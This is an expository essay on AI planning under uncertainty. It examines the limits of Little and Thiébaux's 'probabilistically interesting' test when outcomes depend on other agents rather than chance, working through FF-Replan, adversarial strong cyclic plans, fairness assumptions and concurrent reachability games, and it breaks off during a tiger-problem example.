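# When other people, not chance, decide the outcome: a limit of the "probabilistically interesting" test in planning

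## The test and what it assumes about outcomes

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find actions that lead from a present situation to a goal. A planning program, or planner, receives a description of the possible situations (called states), the actions available in each state, and the effect of each action. In classical planning, every action has exactly one effect, and a solution is a plan, which is a list of actions to carry out in order. Probabilistic planning allows an action to have more than one possible effect. For example, a robot's gripper may drop the block it was lifting, or a car may get a flat tire. The planner has to choose actions without knowing which outcome will follow.

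One simple way to deal with this uncertainty is to ignore it. In nominal-outcome planning, the planner assumes that each action will have its expected result. If something else happens, it replans, which means making a new plan from wherever it ends up. In 2007 Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux, of the Australian National University, described the problems on which this approach does worse than planning with the full probabilities. They called these problems "probabilistically interesting". Their test assumes that the odds are known, as with dice. In a negotiation, a police patrol or a stock market, much of the uncertainty comes from other people, who have their own aims and may adjust to what the planner does. We need to identify the test's assumptions before asking whether it still works in these settings, or whether game theory or a method for unknown odds should replace it.

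### Planning with known odds

The standard model of planning with chance outcomes is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2019) defines it for problems with a goal. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a set of goal states, a cost C(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

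A plan no longer suffices as a solution, because an unlucky outcome may lead to a state for which the list has no instruction. The solution is a policy, a rule that says what to do in each state. The best policy has the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal, and that cost, V*(s), satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V*(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′) ]

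In words, the cost of a state is the cost of the best available action plus the average cost of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Solving the equation exactly is often infeasible because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe the problem, and a full policy may have to cover a large share of those states.

Determinization avoids the equation by replacing each action that has several possible outcomes with one or more actions that each have only one. The result is a classical planning problem, and classical planners are very fast.

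### The planner that won by ignoring the odds

The International Planning Competition held its first probabilistic track in 2004. A server sent each planner a starting state and a goal, the planner sent back an action, and the server drew an outcome and returned the new state. This continued until the planner reached the goal or ran out of time (Yoon, Fern and Givan, *FF-Replan*, 2007). Each planner had up to 30 attempts at a problem and 15 minutes for all of them together. As the organizers expected, most entrants worked by solving MDPs. The winner was FF-Replan, whose developers wrote of its "strawman nature". It kept only the most likely outcome of each action and gave the resulting problem to FF, an existing classical planner. It followed FF's plan until it reached an unexpected state, then called FF again from there.

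Such a crude method could win because ignoring accidents does little harm when every accident is reversible, and the planner can use the time saved to find a plan at all. Several of the problems came from Blocksworld, where a robot builds a tower and sometimes drops a block on the table, then picks it up again. On one of the larger Blocksworld problems, FF-Replan succeeded in all 30 attempts. The only other entrants to succeed even once had either human-written guidance or prior training on the domain.

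Two driving problems from the same competition are almost a controlled comparison. In the first, one of two routes has spare tires along the way and the other has none, and a flat tire without a spare ends the trip. FF-Replan reached its destination in 7 of 30 attempts, while the best entrant succeeded in all 30. The second problem is similar, except that the driver can call the American roadside-assistance club AAA for a spare, at a penalty. With that option, a flat tire no longer led to a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached, and FF-Replan succeeded in all 30 attempts.

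FF-Replan did not enter the next competition, in 2006, but Yoon and his co-authors later ran a newer version on that competition's problems. It had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of nine domains. They thought most competition problems did not test what makes planning under chance difficult, and suggested that future organizers run a replanner on draft problems to make sure it did badly.

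### Little and Thiébaux's conditions

According to Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2024), in *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan*, Little and Thiébaux were responding to suggestions that all probabilistic planning problems might reduce to determinization with replanning. In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (2007), Little and Thiébaux set out to characterize the problems that do not. An online summary of their paper, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, restates their test informally, in slightly different vocabulary, as three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient. The account below follows that summary.

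First, more than one path must lead from the start to the goal. If there is only one path, all planners that find it do equally well.

Second, the planner's choice of action must affect which path it is likely to take. At the state where the paths split, at least two actions must give different probabilities of following a given path. If luck alone decides the path, knowing the odds doesn't help the planner.

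The third condition carries most of the weight: the problem must contain a dead end that the planner can avoid, and can avoid non-trivially. Suppose that a state s lies on some path from the start to the goal, and that actions a and b are both available there. The dead end is avoidable if

P(dead end | s, a) > P(dead end | s, b),

so that choosing b lowers the risk. It is non-trivially avoidable if, in addition, the goal remains possible after either action. The additional clause matters because a planner without any probabilities will already steer clear of an action that leads nowhere except to a dead end; no plan to the goal runs through it. The trap has to lie beside a path that might work.

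Blocksworld fails the third condition because everything that happens there can be undone. A problem also fails it if nothing the planner does changes the probability of any dead end.

The test for "interesting" problems concerns whether a planner succeeds, not how many steps it takes. A planner can therefore waste many steps on a problem that is not "interesting", which is a reason to use the probabilities there too if the extra steps matter. *POrTAL* (2025), which describes a robot planner whose design borrows from FF-Replan, gives the example of a robot looking for a cup that is probably on the desk but may be on the kitchen table, which the robot passes on its way. FF-Replan will generally drive straight to the desk and, if the cup is not there, drive back to the table. It finds the cup either way. In the 2006 Blocksworld problems, FF-Replan took about 73 actions when it succeeded, while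 a rival that solved every problem took about 37.

### The climber

Little and Thiébaux's smallest example is a person stranded on a roof after the ladder has fallen down. Plenty of people are around, and if the climber calls out, "someone will certainly lift the ladder up again". The alternative is to climb down without the ladder, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall. All three conditions hold because both actions can get the climber safely to the ground, the climber chooses between them, and only climbing down risks death, which is a dead end.

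Calling for help is certain to get the climber down, while climbing down alone works 60% of the time, so a planner that uses the probabilities calls for help. The only advantage of climbing down alone is that it takes one action instead of two (calling, then descending by ladder).

Little and Thiébaux considered three ways to determinize such a problem. REPLAN1, the method of the original FF-Replan, keeps only the most likely outcome of each action and looks for the shortest plan. Since a safe descent is more likely than a fall, the model omits the fall, and climbing down alone becomes a one-step plan that is certain to succeed. REPLAN2(shortest) keeps every outcome but turns each one into a separate action with a cost of 1. "Climb down and arrive safely" and "climb down and fall" become two separate actions, as though the climber could choose between them, and the shortest plan uses the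 first.

REPLAN2(most-likely) also gives every outcome its own action, but sets that action's cost to the negative logarithm of the outcome's probability. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total cost is the most probable chain of events that ends at the goal. A safe descent without the ladder costs −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The call and the descent by ladder are both certain, so each costs −ln 1, which is zero. REPLAN2(most-likely) therefore chooses the call, and is the only one of the three to choose correctly.

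| Determinization | Cost of climbing alone | Cost of calling, then using the ladder | Choice | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPLAN1 | 1 | 2 | Climb alone | 60% |
| REPLAN2(shortest) | 1 | 2 | Climb alone | 60% |
| REPLAN2(most-likely) | 0.51 | 0 | Call for help | 100% |

Replanning cannot help with the first two. It can correct a bad assumption only if the planner can still act when the assumption fails, and no action is possible once the climber has died.

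The third method has its own weakness, which the summary mentions without an example, so the one here is invented. Suppose action A leads to each of two safe states with probability 0.45 and to a dead end with probability 0.1. Action B leads to one safe state with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a dead end. A succeeds with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.5. But the most likely single chain through B has probability 0.5, while each chain through A has probability 0.45, so REPLAN2(most-likely) chooses B. Pineda and Zilberstein describe the general fault in determinizing planners, which is that they typically consider an action's outcomes in isolation even though their combined effect matters.

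Dead ends also complicate the full MDP, because the expected cost of reaching a goal from a state with no way out is infinite. Schmalz (2021), in *Replanning with Guarantees for Planning under Uncertainty*, describes one common fix, a "give-up" action that ends the task from any state at a fixed penalty D. In the climber example, if each action has a cost of 1, the expected cost is 1 + 0.4D for climbing alone and 2 for calling for help. Calling is then better whenever D, here the penalty for dying, exceeds the cost of 2.5 actions.

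A determinization can still work on an interesting problem. In *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*, Pineda and Zilberstein (2017) give the example of triangle-tireworld, a driving problem from Little and Thiébaux's paper. Every move may cause a flat tire, spares are available only in some places, and just one route has a spare at every stop. A planner that assumes a flat tire after every move finds the best policy, however large the map. Assuming the worst also works for the climber, because if the fall is certain, calling for help is the only plan left. Somebody must still decide which outcome to keep, and the obvious choice, the most likely outcome, was wrong for the climber. Pineda and Zilberstein had their planner learn this choice on small versions of a problem and then apply it to large ones.

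### Other people as a sure thing

The climber's safe option, calling for help, depends entirely on other people. It works because a bystander hears the call, decides to help and puts the ladder back, and the model treats all of this as a single outcome with probability 1. Similarly, the telephone call in the second driving problem removes the driver's dead end because the model assumes that a roadside-assistance club always answers. This literature therefore included other people, or counterparties, from the start, but treated them as completely reliable.

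This simplification is sensible for a stranded person on a busy street. How far it extends to other cases depends on which part of the test relies on it. The test can be divided into two parts, although this division is an interpretation of the conditions and does not appear in the published summaries. The structural part concerns which outcomes each action can have, which routes lead to the goal, and where the dead ends are. The numerical part concerns which of the available actions makes a dead end less likely.

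The structural half of the test can be applied without probabilities. A neighboring field, fully observable non-deterministic planning, uses models that list the possible outcomes of each action without assigning them probabilities. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) defines a dead end as a reachable state from which the problem has no solution. It also relates these dead ends to those of the all-outcomes determinization, which makes each outcome a separate action. A dead end in the determinized problem is always a dead end in the original, but the reverse does not hold. For example, on a roof with no bystanders, the determinized problem has a plan, "climb down and arrive safely", but no policy can guarantee that the climber gets down.

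In the original climber problem, only one of the two actions can be fatal, so a planner that avoided every action with a possible fatal outcome would choose correctly without knowing whether the risk of a fall was 40% or 4%. The planner needs probabilities once every route carries some risk. Suppose, in a variant of the story, that the street is empty and the climber can go down either the bare wall, with a 40% risk of a fatal fall, or a drainpipe, with a 10% risk. The two actions now have the same possible outcomes, and only their probabilities differ. Even so, the third condition requires only the order of the two risks. The drainpipe would remain the better choice at 5% or 30%, so a planner with rough estimates could apply the test as long as its errors did not reverse the order.

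The sure rescue therefore removes every bad outcome from one option's list, which takes the decision out of the numerical half. If the helper's reliability were unknown, the decision would belong in the numerical half again.

### What the numbers have to be like

The numerical half makes four assumptions, all visible in the expression T(s′ | s, a). First, the probabilities exist, so that every combination of state, action and next state has a number. Second, they are known, because the planner receives T as part of the problem. Third, they stay fixed. In their 2019 definition, Pineda and Zilberstein call the transition function "stationary", which means that the same action in the same state has the same odds on the hundredth try as on the first. Fourth, they do not depend on the planner's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, because T is conditioned only on the current state and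 the chosen action.

These assumptions held in the competitions because the organizers wrote each problem in a formal language, specifying the probability of every effect, and a simulator ran it. For blocks and tires, the assumptions are at least reasonable approximations outside a competition too. A tire is no more likely to go flat because the driver has no spare today or never carries one.

Each assumption can fail separately when a person determines the outcome. A stranger's willingness to help may have no well-defined probability, or it may have one that the climber cannot learn. The probability may also drop with each call as the people below get tired of the shouting. The fourth assumption can fail if the neighbors know that this climber always climbs down alone when nobody comes within a minute, because some of them may then stay indoors. In that case, the odds that a call succeeds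 depend on what the climber would do if it failed, and T does not include that information. An opponent who can block every retry threatens the structural half as well, since a state that offers a way out under chance may offer none against someone determined to block it.

Competition designers have since made some progress toward including people who react to the planner. Geißer, Speck and Keller report in *An Analysis of the Probabilistic Track of the IPC 2018* that the competitions responded to the dominance of determinization by shifting to probabilistically interesting problems. In one 2018 problem that they describe this way, the planner must save an endangered Australian fish whose springs become connected only in the rainy season, depending on how much rain falls. In another 2018 problem, Wildlife Preserve, the planner sends rangers to protect parts of a reserve from poachers. The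 poachers choose where to strike based on their own preferences and on where they expect the rangers to be, which they predict by remembering the rangers' decisions over a set number of past steps. A good planner can exploit this by luring them into an area where rangers are waiting. Policies based on determinization were informative when the poachers' memory was short, but their quality fell quickly as that memory grew longer.

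Wildlife Preserve is nevertheless an ordinary MDP. The poachers' memory can be part of the state, and their rule for responding to it is part of T, which the planner receives in advance. A counterparty who reacts to past actions by a fixed and known rule therefore satisfies all four assumptions, and the test applies unchanged. Real poachers may also predict what the rangers will do, or drop a habit after it gets some of them caught.

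## A five-state problem with an opponent who can block every retry

Replanning works well when bad luck does not last, as with dropped blocks in Blocksworld, but an opponent can make it last. Six years before Little and Thiébaux published their test, Jensen, Veloso and Bowling described a small problem of this kind in *OBDD-Based Optimistic and Strong Cyclic Adversarial Planning* (2001). They had in mind domains such as robot soccer, where a planner controls one team and cannot assume anything about how the other will behave.

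The problem has a starting state I, a goal G, a dead end D, and two states in between, F and U. At every move, the planner and the opponent simultaneously choose a sign, plus or minus. At I, only the planner's sign matters. Plus leads to F and minus leads to U. From F or U, the planner reaches G whenever the two choose different signs. F and U differ only in what happens when the signs match.

| Planner's sign | Opponent's sign | Result at F | Result at U |
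|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | Stay at F | Stay at U |
| + | − | Goal | Goal |
| − | + | Goal | Goal |
| − | − | Stay at F | Dead end D |

At F, the planner loses one move if the signs match. At U, a match on plus also loses one move, but a match on minus makes the goal unreachable, so plus is the safe sign there and minus is the risky one.

### Plans that rely on retrying

Camacho and McIlraith's *Strong-Cyclic Planning when Fairness is Not a Valid Assumption* sets out the terms that planning without probabilities uses for how much a plan guarantees. A weak plan reaches the goal if the outcomes happen to be favorable. A strong plan reaches it within a bounded number of steps, whatever the outcomes are. A strong cyclic plan may loop, but it never enters a state from which it can no longer reach the goal. For the climber on the roof, climbing down without the ladder is a weak plan and calling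 for help is a strong one. A robot that tries to lift a block until it succeeds is following a strong cyclic plan.

D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina (2018), in *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis*, describe strong cyclic plans as those that "re-try until success is obtained". Such a plan can still fail if the same bad outcome recurs forever. To exclude this, planners assume fairness, meaning that an action repeated forever in the same state will eventually produce each of its possible outcomes. D'Ippolito et al. point out that the original definition of strong cyclic plans and the algorithms for finding them left this assumption implicit, and they state it formally.

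When chance decides the outcomes, fairness is a very modest assumption. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning in Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2020) gives the known proof that a policy with finite memory reaches a goal state under fairness exactly when it reaches one with probability 1. Each possible outcome can have any probability above zero, so a grip that holds once in a million attempts is enough.

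The five-state problem has no strong plan, because the signs could match at every move, but it does have a strong cyclic plan. The older algorithm for finding such plans does not represent the opponent separately. It treats the opponent's choice as uncertainty about the result of the planner's own action. Minus at U can then lead to the goal or the dead end, so the algorithm discards it. Plus at U can lead to the goal or another try, so the algorithm keeps it. The resulting plan allows either sign at I, either sign at F, and only plus at U.

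Because playing minus at U could be fatal, the opponent can expect the planner to play plus there every time. The opponent can then keep the planner at U forever by always playing plus too. The goal remains a possible outcome of every attempt but never occurs. If the planner went to F and mixed its signs, the opponent could not block it in this way.

### How the adversarial algorithm removes U

Jensen and colleagues' solution was to represent the opponent's actions separately and to require that every state in a plan be "fair". The word is slightly unfortunate, because this is a property of a state and has nothing to do with the fairness assumption about outcomes. Let V be a set of states that the algorithm has already covered, starting with the goal. A state s is fair with respect to V and a plan if, for every action e that the opponent could take in s, the plan contains an action a for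 s such that the pair (a, e) may lead into V. In symbols,

for all e there exists a such that T(s, a, e, s′) holds for some s′ in V,

where T here records only whether a transition is possible.

The algorithm works backward from G. Both F and U can reach G in one move, and both are fair at first because whichever sign the opponent plays, the other gets through. Next, the algorithm deletes every action that might lead out of the states it has covered. It deletes minus at U, which might lead to D. No action at U now gets through when the opponent plays plus, so U is no longer fair and the algorithm deletes it too. F keeps both signs because neither can lead to D. The algorithm then steps back once more and adds I, with plus as its only permitted action. The finished plan is to play plus at I, then either sign at F.

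"Either sign" has to mean a random choice. In a fair state, by definition, the planner has an action that works against each of the opponent's actions, though not necessarily the same one each time, and it must commit before it sees what the opponent has done. A random draw picks the right action with positive probability. Jensen and colleagues prove that a planner who draws at random from a strong cyclic adversarial plan will eventually reach the goal, whatever the opponent does. If the planner is at most m stages from the goal and advances one stage with probability at least r at each move, then any run of m moves succeeds with probability at least r^m. The chance that n such runs all fail is at most (1 − r^m)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The proof holds even if the opponent knows the domain and the plan, as long as the result of each draw stays secret until both sides have moved.

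The paper also has a more permissive algorithm for optimistic adversarial plans. It checks that states are fair but does not delete actions that risk a dead end. It keeps U with both signs, and guarantees only that, under random choice, the planner has some chance of reaching the goal from every state the plan covers.

### No dead ends, and still stuck

To measure how their algorithm scaled, Jensen and colleagues built a larger version with no counterpart of D and two rows of states, each leading step by step to the goal. The planner can choose plus or minus in the lower row but only plus in the upper row. In either row, it moves forward one step when the signs differ and stays where it is when they match. It can switch from the lower row to the upper row at any time, but it cannot switch back.

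The algorithm handled 65,536 states in under 32 seconds on a 500 MHz Pentium III. It took about twice as long as the older strong cyclic algorithm but produced a much better plan. The older algorithm permits the switch to the upper row, where an opponent who always plays plus can hold the planner forever. In a problem with N states, a planner that chooses with equal probability among its three permitted actions in the lower row avoids the switch with probability 2/3 at each move, and needs at least N/2 − 1 moves to get through. Its worst-case chance of success is therefore below (2/3)^(N/2−1), which is less than four in a million for 64 states.

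This version is useful for examining Little and Thiébaux's test, although neither paper makes the comparison. Suppose first that a fair coin chooses the opponent's sign. Every attempt in either row then succeeds with probability 1/2, and each step takes two moves on average. The goal remains reachable from every state, so the problem fails the third condition, which requires an avoidable dead end, and is not probabilistically interesting. A replanner that ignores the odds will reach the goal with probability 1, even if it enters the upper row.

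If the coin is replaced by an opponent who wants the planner to fail, the conclusion is wrong. The upper row becomes a trap, and so does the lower row for any planner whose next sign the opponent can predict. Replanners tend to be predictable. A classical planner that always breaks ties the same way returns the same plan from the same state, so it tries the same sign again after each failure, and the opponent can block it every time by copying that sign. If the planner instead picks its sign at random with equal odds, each move succeeds with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent plays, and the planner needs N − 2 moves on average to cover the whole row.

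The list of possible outcomes is the same in both cases, so the structural half of the test fails along with the numerical half. A natural repair would be to count as a dead end any state in which the opponent can keep the planner from the goal. That correctly classes the upper row as a dead end. In the lower row, however, the opponent can hold a predictable planner but not an unpredictable one, so the answer depends on how the planner chooses its actions. Whether a state is a dead end depends only on the map under chance, but against an opponent it also depends on the kinds of policy open to the planner.

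The original state U shows a different failure. If a coin chooses the opponent's sign, U satisfies the third condition because minus leads to D half the time, plus never does, and the goal is possible after either. The best policy under those odds is to play plus until it works, which succeeds with probability 1. The same policy never succeeds against an opponent who expects it. A planner that treats the opponent as a coin can therefore go wrong by relying on the resulting probabilities.

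### Why random choices help against an opponent

Random choices never improve on the best fixed choice in an MDP. If a planner randomizes between two actions, its expected cost is a weighted average of their costs, which cannot be less than the lower of the two. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) explains that when the number of states is finite and the aim is to reach a target, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal, both in MDPs and in games where the two sides take turns.

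It fails when both sides move at once. Let V(s) be the highest probability of reaching the goal that the planner can guarantee from state s. Its equation has the same general form as Bellman's, with an extra step for the opponent:

V(s) = max over π of min over e of Σ π(a) · T(s′ | s, a, e) · V(s′)

The sum runs over the planner's actions a and the next states s′. The planner chooses each action with a probability given by π, e is the opponent's action, and V(G) = 1. The planner sets these probabilities first, and the opponent then picks the action that is worst for the planner given those probabilities.

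A single move at F shows the difference. If the planner plays plus for certain or minus for certain, the worst reply is the same sign, and the chance of success on that move is 0. If it plays each with probability 1/2, its chance of success is 1/2 whatever the reply. Mixing does better than either move alone because the opponent has to choose one reply to both, and the reply that defeats one move loses to the other.

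De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, illustrate the same structure with a snowball fight. One player throws a snowball at either the left or the right window of a house, while the other stands inside behind one of them. For any fixed sequence of throws, some sequence of hiding places avoids every snowball. If a coin toss decides each throw, the player inside is hit with probability 1/2 per round, and so is certain to be hit eventually. Randomizing no longer helps if the player inside can see each snowball coming and step aside, because the players then move in turn rather than at the same time.

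It also disappears if the opponent follows a fixed policy that the planner knows, as the poachers do in Wildlife Preserve. The problem is then an ordinary MDP, and other agents are only part of the environment, as Littman (1994) observes in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Against an opponent who always plays plus at U, the planner's best response is minus, which wins at once. Against one who plays each sign half the time, the best response is to play plus until it works. Neither response is random. The planner gains from randomizing only because the opponent may be choosing a best response of its own.

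### How dangerous is U?

Jensen and colleagues' main algorithm excludes U, but a planner at U can do very well against any opponent who cannot see the planner's current move. Suppose that at each move the planner plays minus, the risky sign, with a small probability p, and otherwise plays plus.

The play at U ends at the latest when the opponent first plays minus. If the planner plays plus at that move it reaches the goal, and if it plays minus it falls into D. The play may also end earlier, if the planner plays minus against a plus, but that leads to the goal. So the only way into D is for the planner to play minus at the very move on which the opponent first does. The opponent may choose that moment on the basis of everything that has happened so far, but the planner's draw at that moment is independent of it. Hence

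P(dead end) = p · P(the opponent plays minus while the planner is still at U) ≤ p.

The play cannot go on forever either. If the opponent keeps playing plus, the planner is still at U after n moves with probability (1 − p)^n, which tends to zero. Every play that avoids D therefore reaches the goal, apart from a set of plays with probability zero, and

P(goal) ≥ 1 − p.

De Alfaro and colleagues state this result for a game they call hide-or-run, which is U in other clothes. A player hides behind a small hill from an opponent who has a single snowball. Hiding corresponds to plus and running home to minus; for the opponent, waiting corresponds to plus and throwing to minus. The player gets home safely unless the run and the throw coincide. Kiefer and colleagues also work out the exact probability for an opponent who throws with a constant probability x on each move:

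P(goal) = 1 − xp / (p + x(1 − p))

With p = 0.01, an opponent who throws immediately (x = 1) wins 1% of the time. One who throws with probability 0.01 per move wins about 0.5% of the time. One who never throws always loses, but delays the planner by 100 moves on average.

In *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games*, Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021) use the same game to show that the guaranteed probability of success approaches 1 as p shrinks, but drops to 0 at p = 0, when the policy always takes the safe action. No policy guarantees success with probability 1, even if it changes p from move to move, because a policy that never risks minus can wait forever, and one that risks it at some move loses with positive probability to an opponent who strikes at that move.

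The equation for V has the same problem. Its solution at U, V(U) = 1, is correct as a limit. But the odds that maximize the right-hand side are plus with certainty, which, like minus with certainty and unlike all other odds, guarantees nothing. If a planner solved the equation and followed its maximizing actions, the opponent could keep it at U indefinitely.

De Alfaro and colleagues use three terms for these guarantees. The planner wins surely if every possible play reaches the goal, almost surely if it has a policy that reaches the goal with probability 1, and limit-surely if for every ε > 0 it has a policy that reaches the goal with probability above 1 − ε. F is almost-sure but not sure, and U is limit-sure but not almost-sure. In an MDP, limit-sure winning always implies almost-sure winning, so a planner that handles only chance does not need to check for the difference.

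Excluding U does no harm in the five-state problem, because the planner can go to F, where it reaches the goal with probability 1 in two moves on average, and no policy at U matches that guarantee. If F did not exist and I led only to U, however, the algorithm would report failure even though a planner could succeed 99% of the time. Jensen and colleagues prove that if a strong cyclic adversarial plan exists, the value of the corresponding game is 1. They do not claim the converse, and U is a counterexample to it.

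The better argument for leaving U out is how long it can take to get from there to the goal. An opponent who only waits can hold the planner at U for 1/p moves on average, so a guarantee of 99.9999% may take a million moves. With a deadline, the trade-off can be calculated exactly (this calculation is not taken from these papers). Suppose the planner fails unless it reaches the goal within n moves at U. It can secretly pick one of n + 1 equally likely options, which are to play minus on one of the n moves or on none. If the opponent plays minus, the planner fails only if it picked the move on which the opponent first does so. If the opponent never plays minus, the planner fails only if it picked "none". Either way, it fails with probability 1/(n + 1). The opponent can choose when to play minus in the same way, so the planner can't do better. Ten moves therefore allow a guarantee of 10/11,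 or about 91%, and a guarantee of 99% needs 99 moves.

A single U is quite tolerable on these terms, but a chain of similar states is not. Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen, in *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*, imagine Dante climbing the seven terraces of Purgatory. Each day Lucifer hides a penny, heads or tails up, and Dante guesses which. A correct guess takes Dante up one terrace, a wrong guess of heads sends him back to the first, and a wrong guess of tails loses him Paradise for good. Dante can get to Paradise with a probability as close to 1 as he likes, but any policy that guarantees even a 3/4 chance allows Lucifer to keep him in Purgatory for roughly 10^25 years. In one such policy from the paper, Dante guesses tails on the first terrace with probability (1/4)^64, or about 3 × 10^−39. As the number of terraces grows, the necessary probabilities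 shrink doubly exponentially, so the number of zeros after the decimal point grows exponentially. A planner that must pass many states like U would usually do better to treat them as closed.

### Stating which outcomes to rely on

Later planning research has instead mostly kept the simpler model, in which the planner's own actions have several possible outcomes. The modeler then specifies which of these outcomes retrying will eventually produce.

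Camacho and McIlraith label each transition fair or unfair. They contrast an elevator button, which will eventually open the doors if someone keeps pressing it, with a lottery, in which no amount of playing guarantees that a particular number will come up. In their example, a robot must move block A from the top of block B to the table, but its gripper sometimes drops the block it is lifting. One valid strong cyclic plan is to keep lifting A and putting it back on B until the gripper drops it on the table. This plan works only if the gripper remains prone to failure. If the modeler labels the drop unfair, the planner can no longer rely on it and must find the sensible plan of lifting A and putting it on the table.

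Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2022), in *FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*, state fairness assumptions action by action and allow conditions on them. An assumption A/B, where A and B are sets of actions, means that the actions in A are fair as long as the planner uses those in B only finitely often. If B is empty, the actions in A are always fair. Actions that appear in no set A are adversarial, and the plan has to succeed even if their useful outcomes never occur. In one example, action a leads from the start to one of two intermediate states, and action b leads from either of them to the goal or back to the start. The only available policy alternates a and b. This policy is a solution if b is fair, even if a is adversarial, because both outcomes of a lead to another attempt at b. If b is adversarial, the policy is not a solution, even if a is fair.

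Both methods would detect the trap in the upper row of Jensen and colleagues' larger problem if somebody labeled the planner's moves there as unfair or adversarial. With the same labels in the lower row, they would report a trap there too, because each sign might fail forever if used alone, and the policies in these models do not randomize. The modeler could avoid this by giving the planner another action, "toss a coin for the sign", and labeling its outcomes as fair in the lower row. That label would be justified whatever the opponent did, since the randomness would come from the planner's own coin. But the modeler would have to notice beforehand that the coin helps, whereas Jensen and colleagues' algorithm works this out from the separate list of the opponent's actions.

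A fairness assumption can also guarantee less than it appears to. Aminof and colleagues give an example with three states in a line, l, m and r, and a single action. From l or r the action leads to m, and from m it leads to either l or r. Suppose the goal is to be at l and then at l again two moves later. If chance decides the moves from m, this happens with probability 1. But an opponent who strictly alternates between l and r produces both outcomes infinitely often, as fairness requires, and the goal is never reached. An opponent can therefore satisfy the fairness assumption and still block goals that depend on the order of events.

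These extensions require more computation. Planning under the ordinary fairness assumption can already take time exponential in the length of the problem's description. D'Ippolito and colleagues note that the general problem of synthesizing a program from a logical specification, which could express any of these assumptions, takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Rodriguez and colleagues prove that their version is at least as hard as ordinary fair planning but easier than general synthesis, since it can be solved in nondeterministic exponential time. In their experiments, a general synthesis tool reached its half-hour limit without solving a problem with 14 states that their own complete planner solved in about a hundredth of a second. Their planner solved test problems with 512 states in about a minute or less but ran out of memory at 1,024. Two faster variants solved larger problems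 but sometimes missed a solution that exists.

The calculation takes less time when the game is written out state by state, with the opponent's actions listed separately. De Alfaro and colleagues give algorithms that find all the states from which the planner can win almost surely or limit-surely. The algorithms' running time grows at most with the square of the game's size, and they use only whether each transition is impossible, possible or certain, not the probabilities of chance events.

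## The tiger problem with a second agent: noise or a mind to be modelled

Jensen and colleagues listed the opponent's actions separately because treating them as luck had led to a bad plan. The simpler model is still attractive because a planner that counts another agent's choices among the random outcomes of its own actions needs only an ordinary MDP. This model is exactly right for some agents, but for others it fails in ways that more data won't fix.

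### Two walkers in a hallway

*Planning for Interactions among Autonomous Agents*, by Au, Kuter and Nau, begins with two walkers meeting head-on in a hallway. The first steps to the right. They can pass if the second also steps to their own right, but they block each other if the second steps left. A planner that controls the first walker can leave the second out of the model by giving "step right" two possible outcomes, "clear" and "blocked". If the walker is blocked, they wait, and the way may then be clear or still blocked.

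So far the model only lists what might happen. Au and colleagues then add a predictive model, which gives the probability of each of the other agent's actions in each state. In their example the second walker steps right with probability 3/4, so "clear" has probability 3/4 and "blocked" 1/4. In general, if the other agent takes action e in state s with probability σ(e | s), then

T_σ(s′ | s, a) = Σ over e of σ(e | s) · T(s′ | s, a, e).

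*Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) uses the same construction for any number of other agents. If the planner knows σ and σ never changes, the result is an ordinary MDP and all of Little and Thiébaux's test applies, as it did with the poachers in Wildlife Preserve. Whether the counterparty is kind, selfish or hostile makes no difference, because its motives affect the planner only through σ.

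In the hallway as described, a blocked walker can always try again, so there is no dead end and a replanner does well. In an invented variant, the first walker carries a tray of glasses that a collision would break. Stepping right has a 1/4 risk of breakage, stepping left 3/4, and backing into a doorway is safe but slower. All three conditions now hold. A nominal-outcome planner steps right and loses the glasses a quarter of the time, while a planner that uses the probabilities backs into the doorway.

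Au and colleagues also rely on the absence of dead ends. In one of their problems, a robot carries packages around a building while a child opens and closes the doors. With n doors, each action by the robot has 2^n possible outcomes. In another, a hunter chases prey around a grid. Neither problem has a dead end, so the planner can replan after every move instead of preparing for outcomes that never occur. The hunter can keep moving toward one of the prey.

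That method is certain to work only under the fairness assumption, which here means that the prey will eventually vary its response to the same situation. Prey that is trying to escape may never do so. On a two-by-two grid, if the prey starts in the corner opposite the hunter and sees each of the hunter's moves before making its own, it can move to the corner opposite the hunter every time.

### One agent and a tiger

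Everyone in the hallway can see where everyone else is. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) studies a harder case, in which the planner also has to guess what another agent knows. It starts from a standard puzzle for partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), which are MDPs whose state the planner cannot see. The planner therefore holds a belief, which gives a probability for each possible state.

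A prize is behind one of two doors, and a tiger is behind the other. On each turn, the agent either opens a door or listens for a growl, which it hears from the correct side 85% of the time. The reward is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for finding the tiger and −1 for listening. Let p be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p). If only one turn remains, this is better than listening when p is above 0.9.

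A single growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is there from 0.5 to 0.85, which is not enough to justify opening the right-hand door. A second growl from the left raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of about 6.7.

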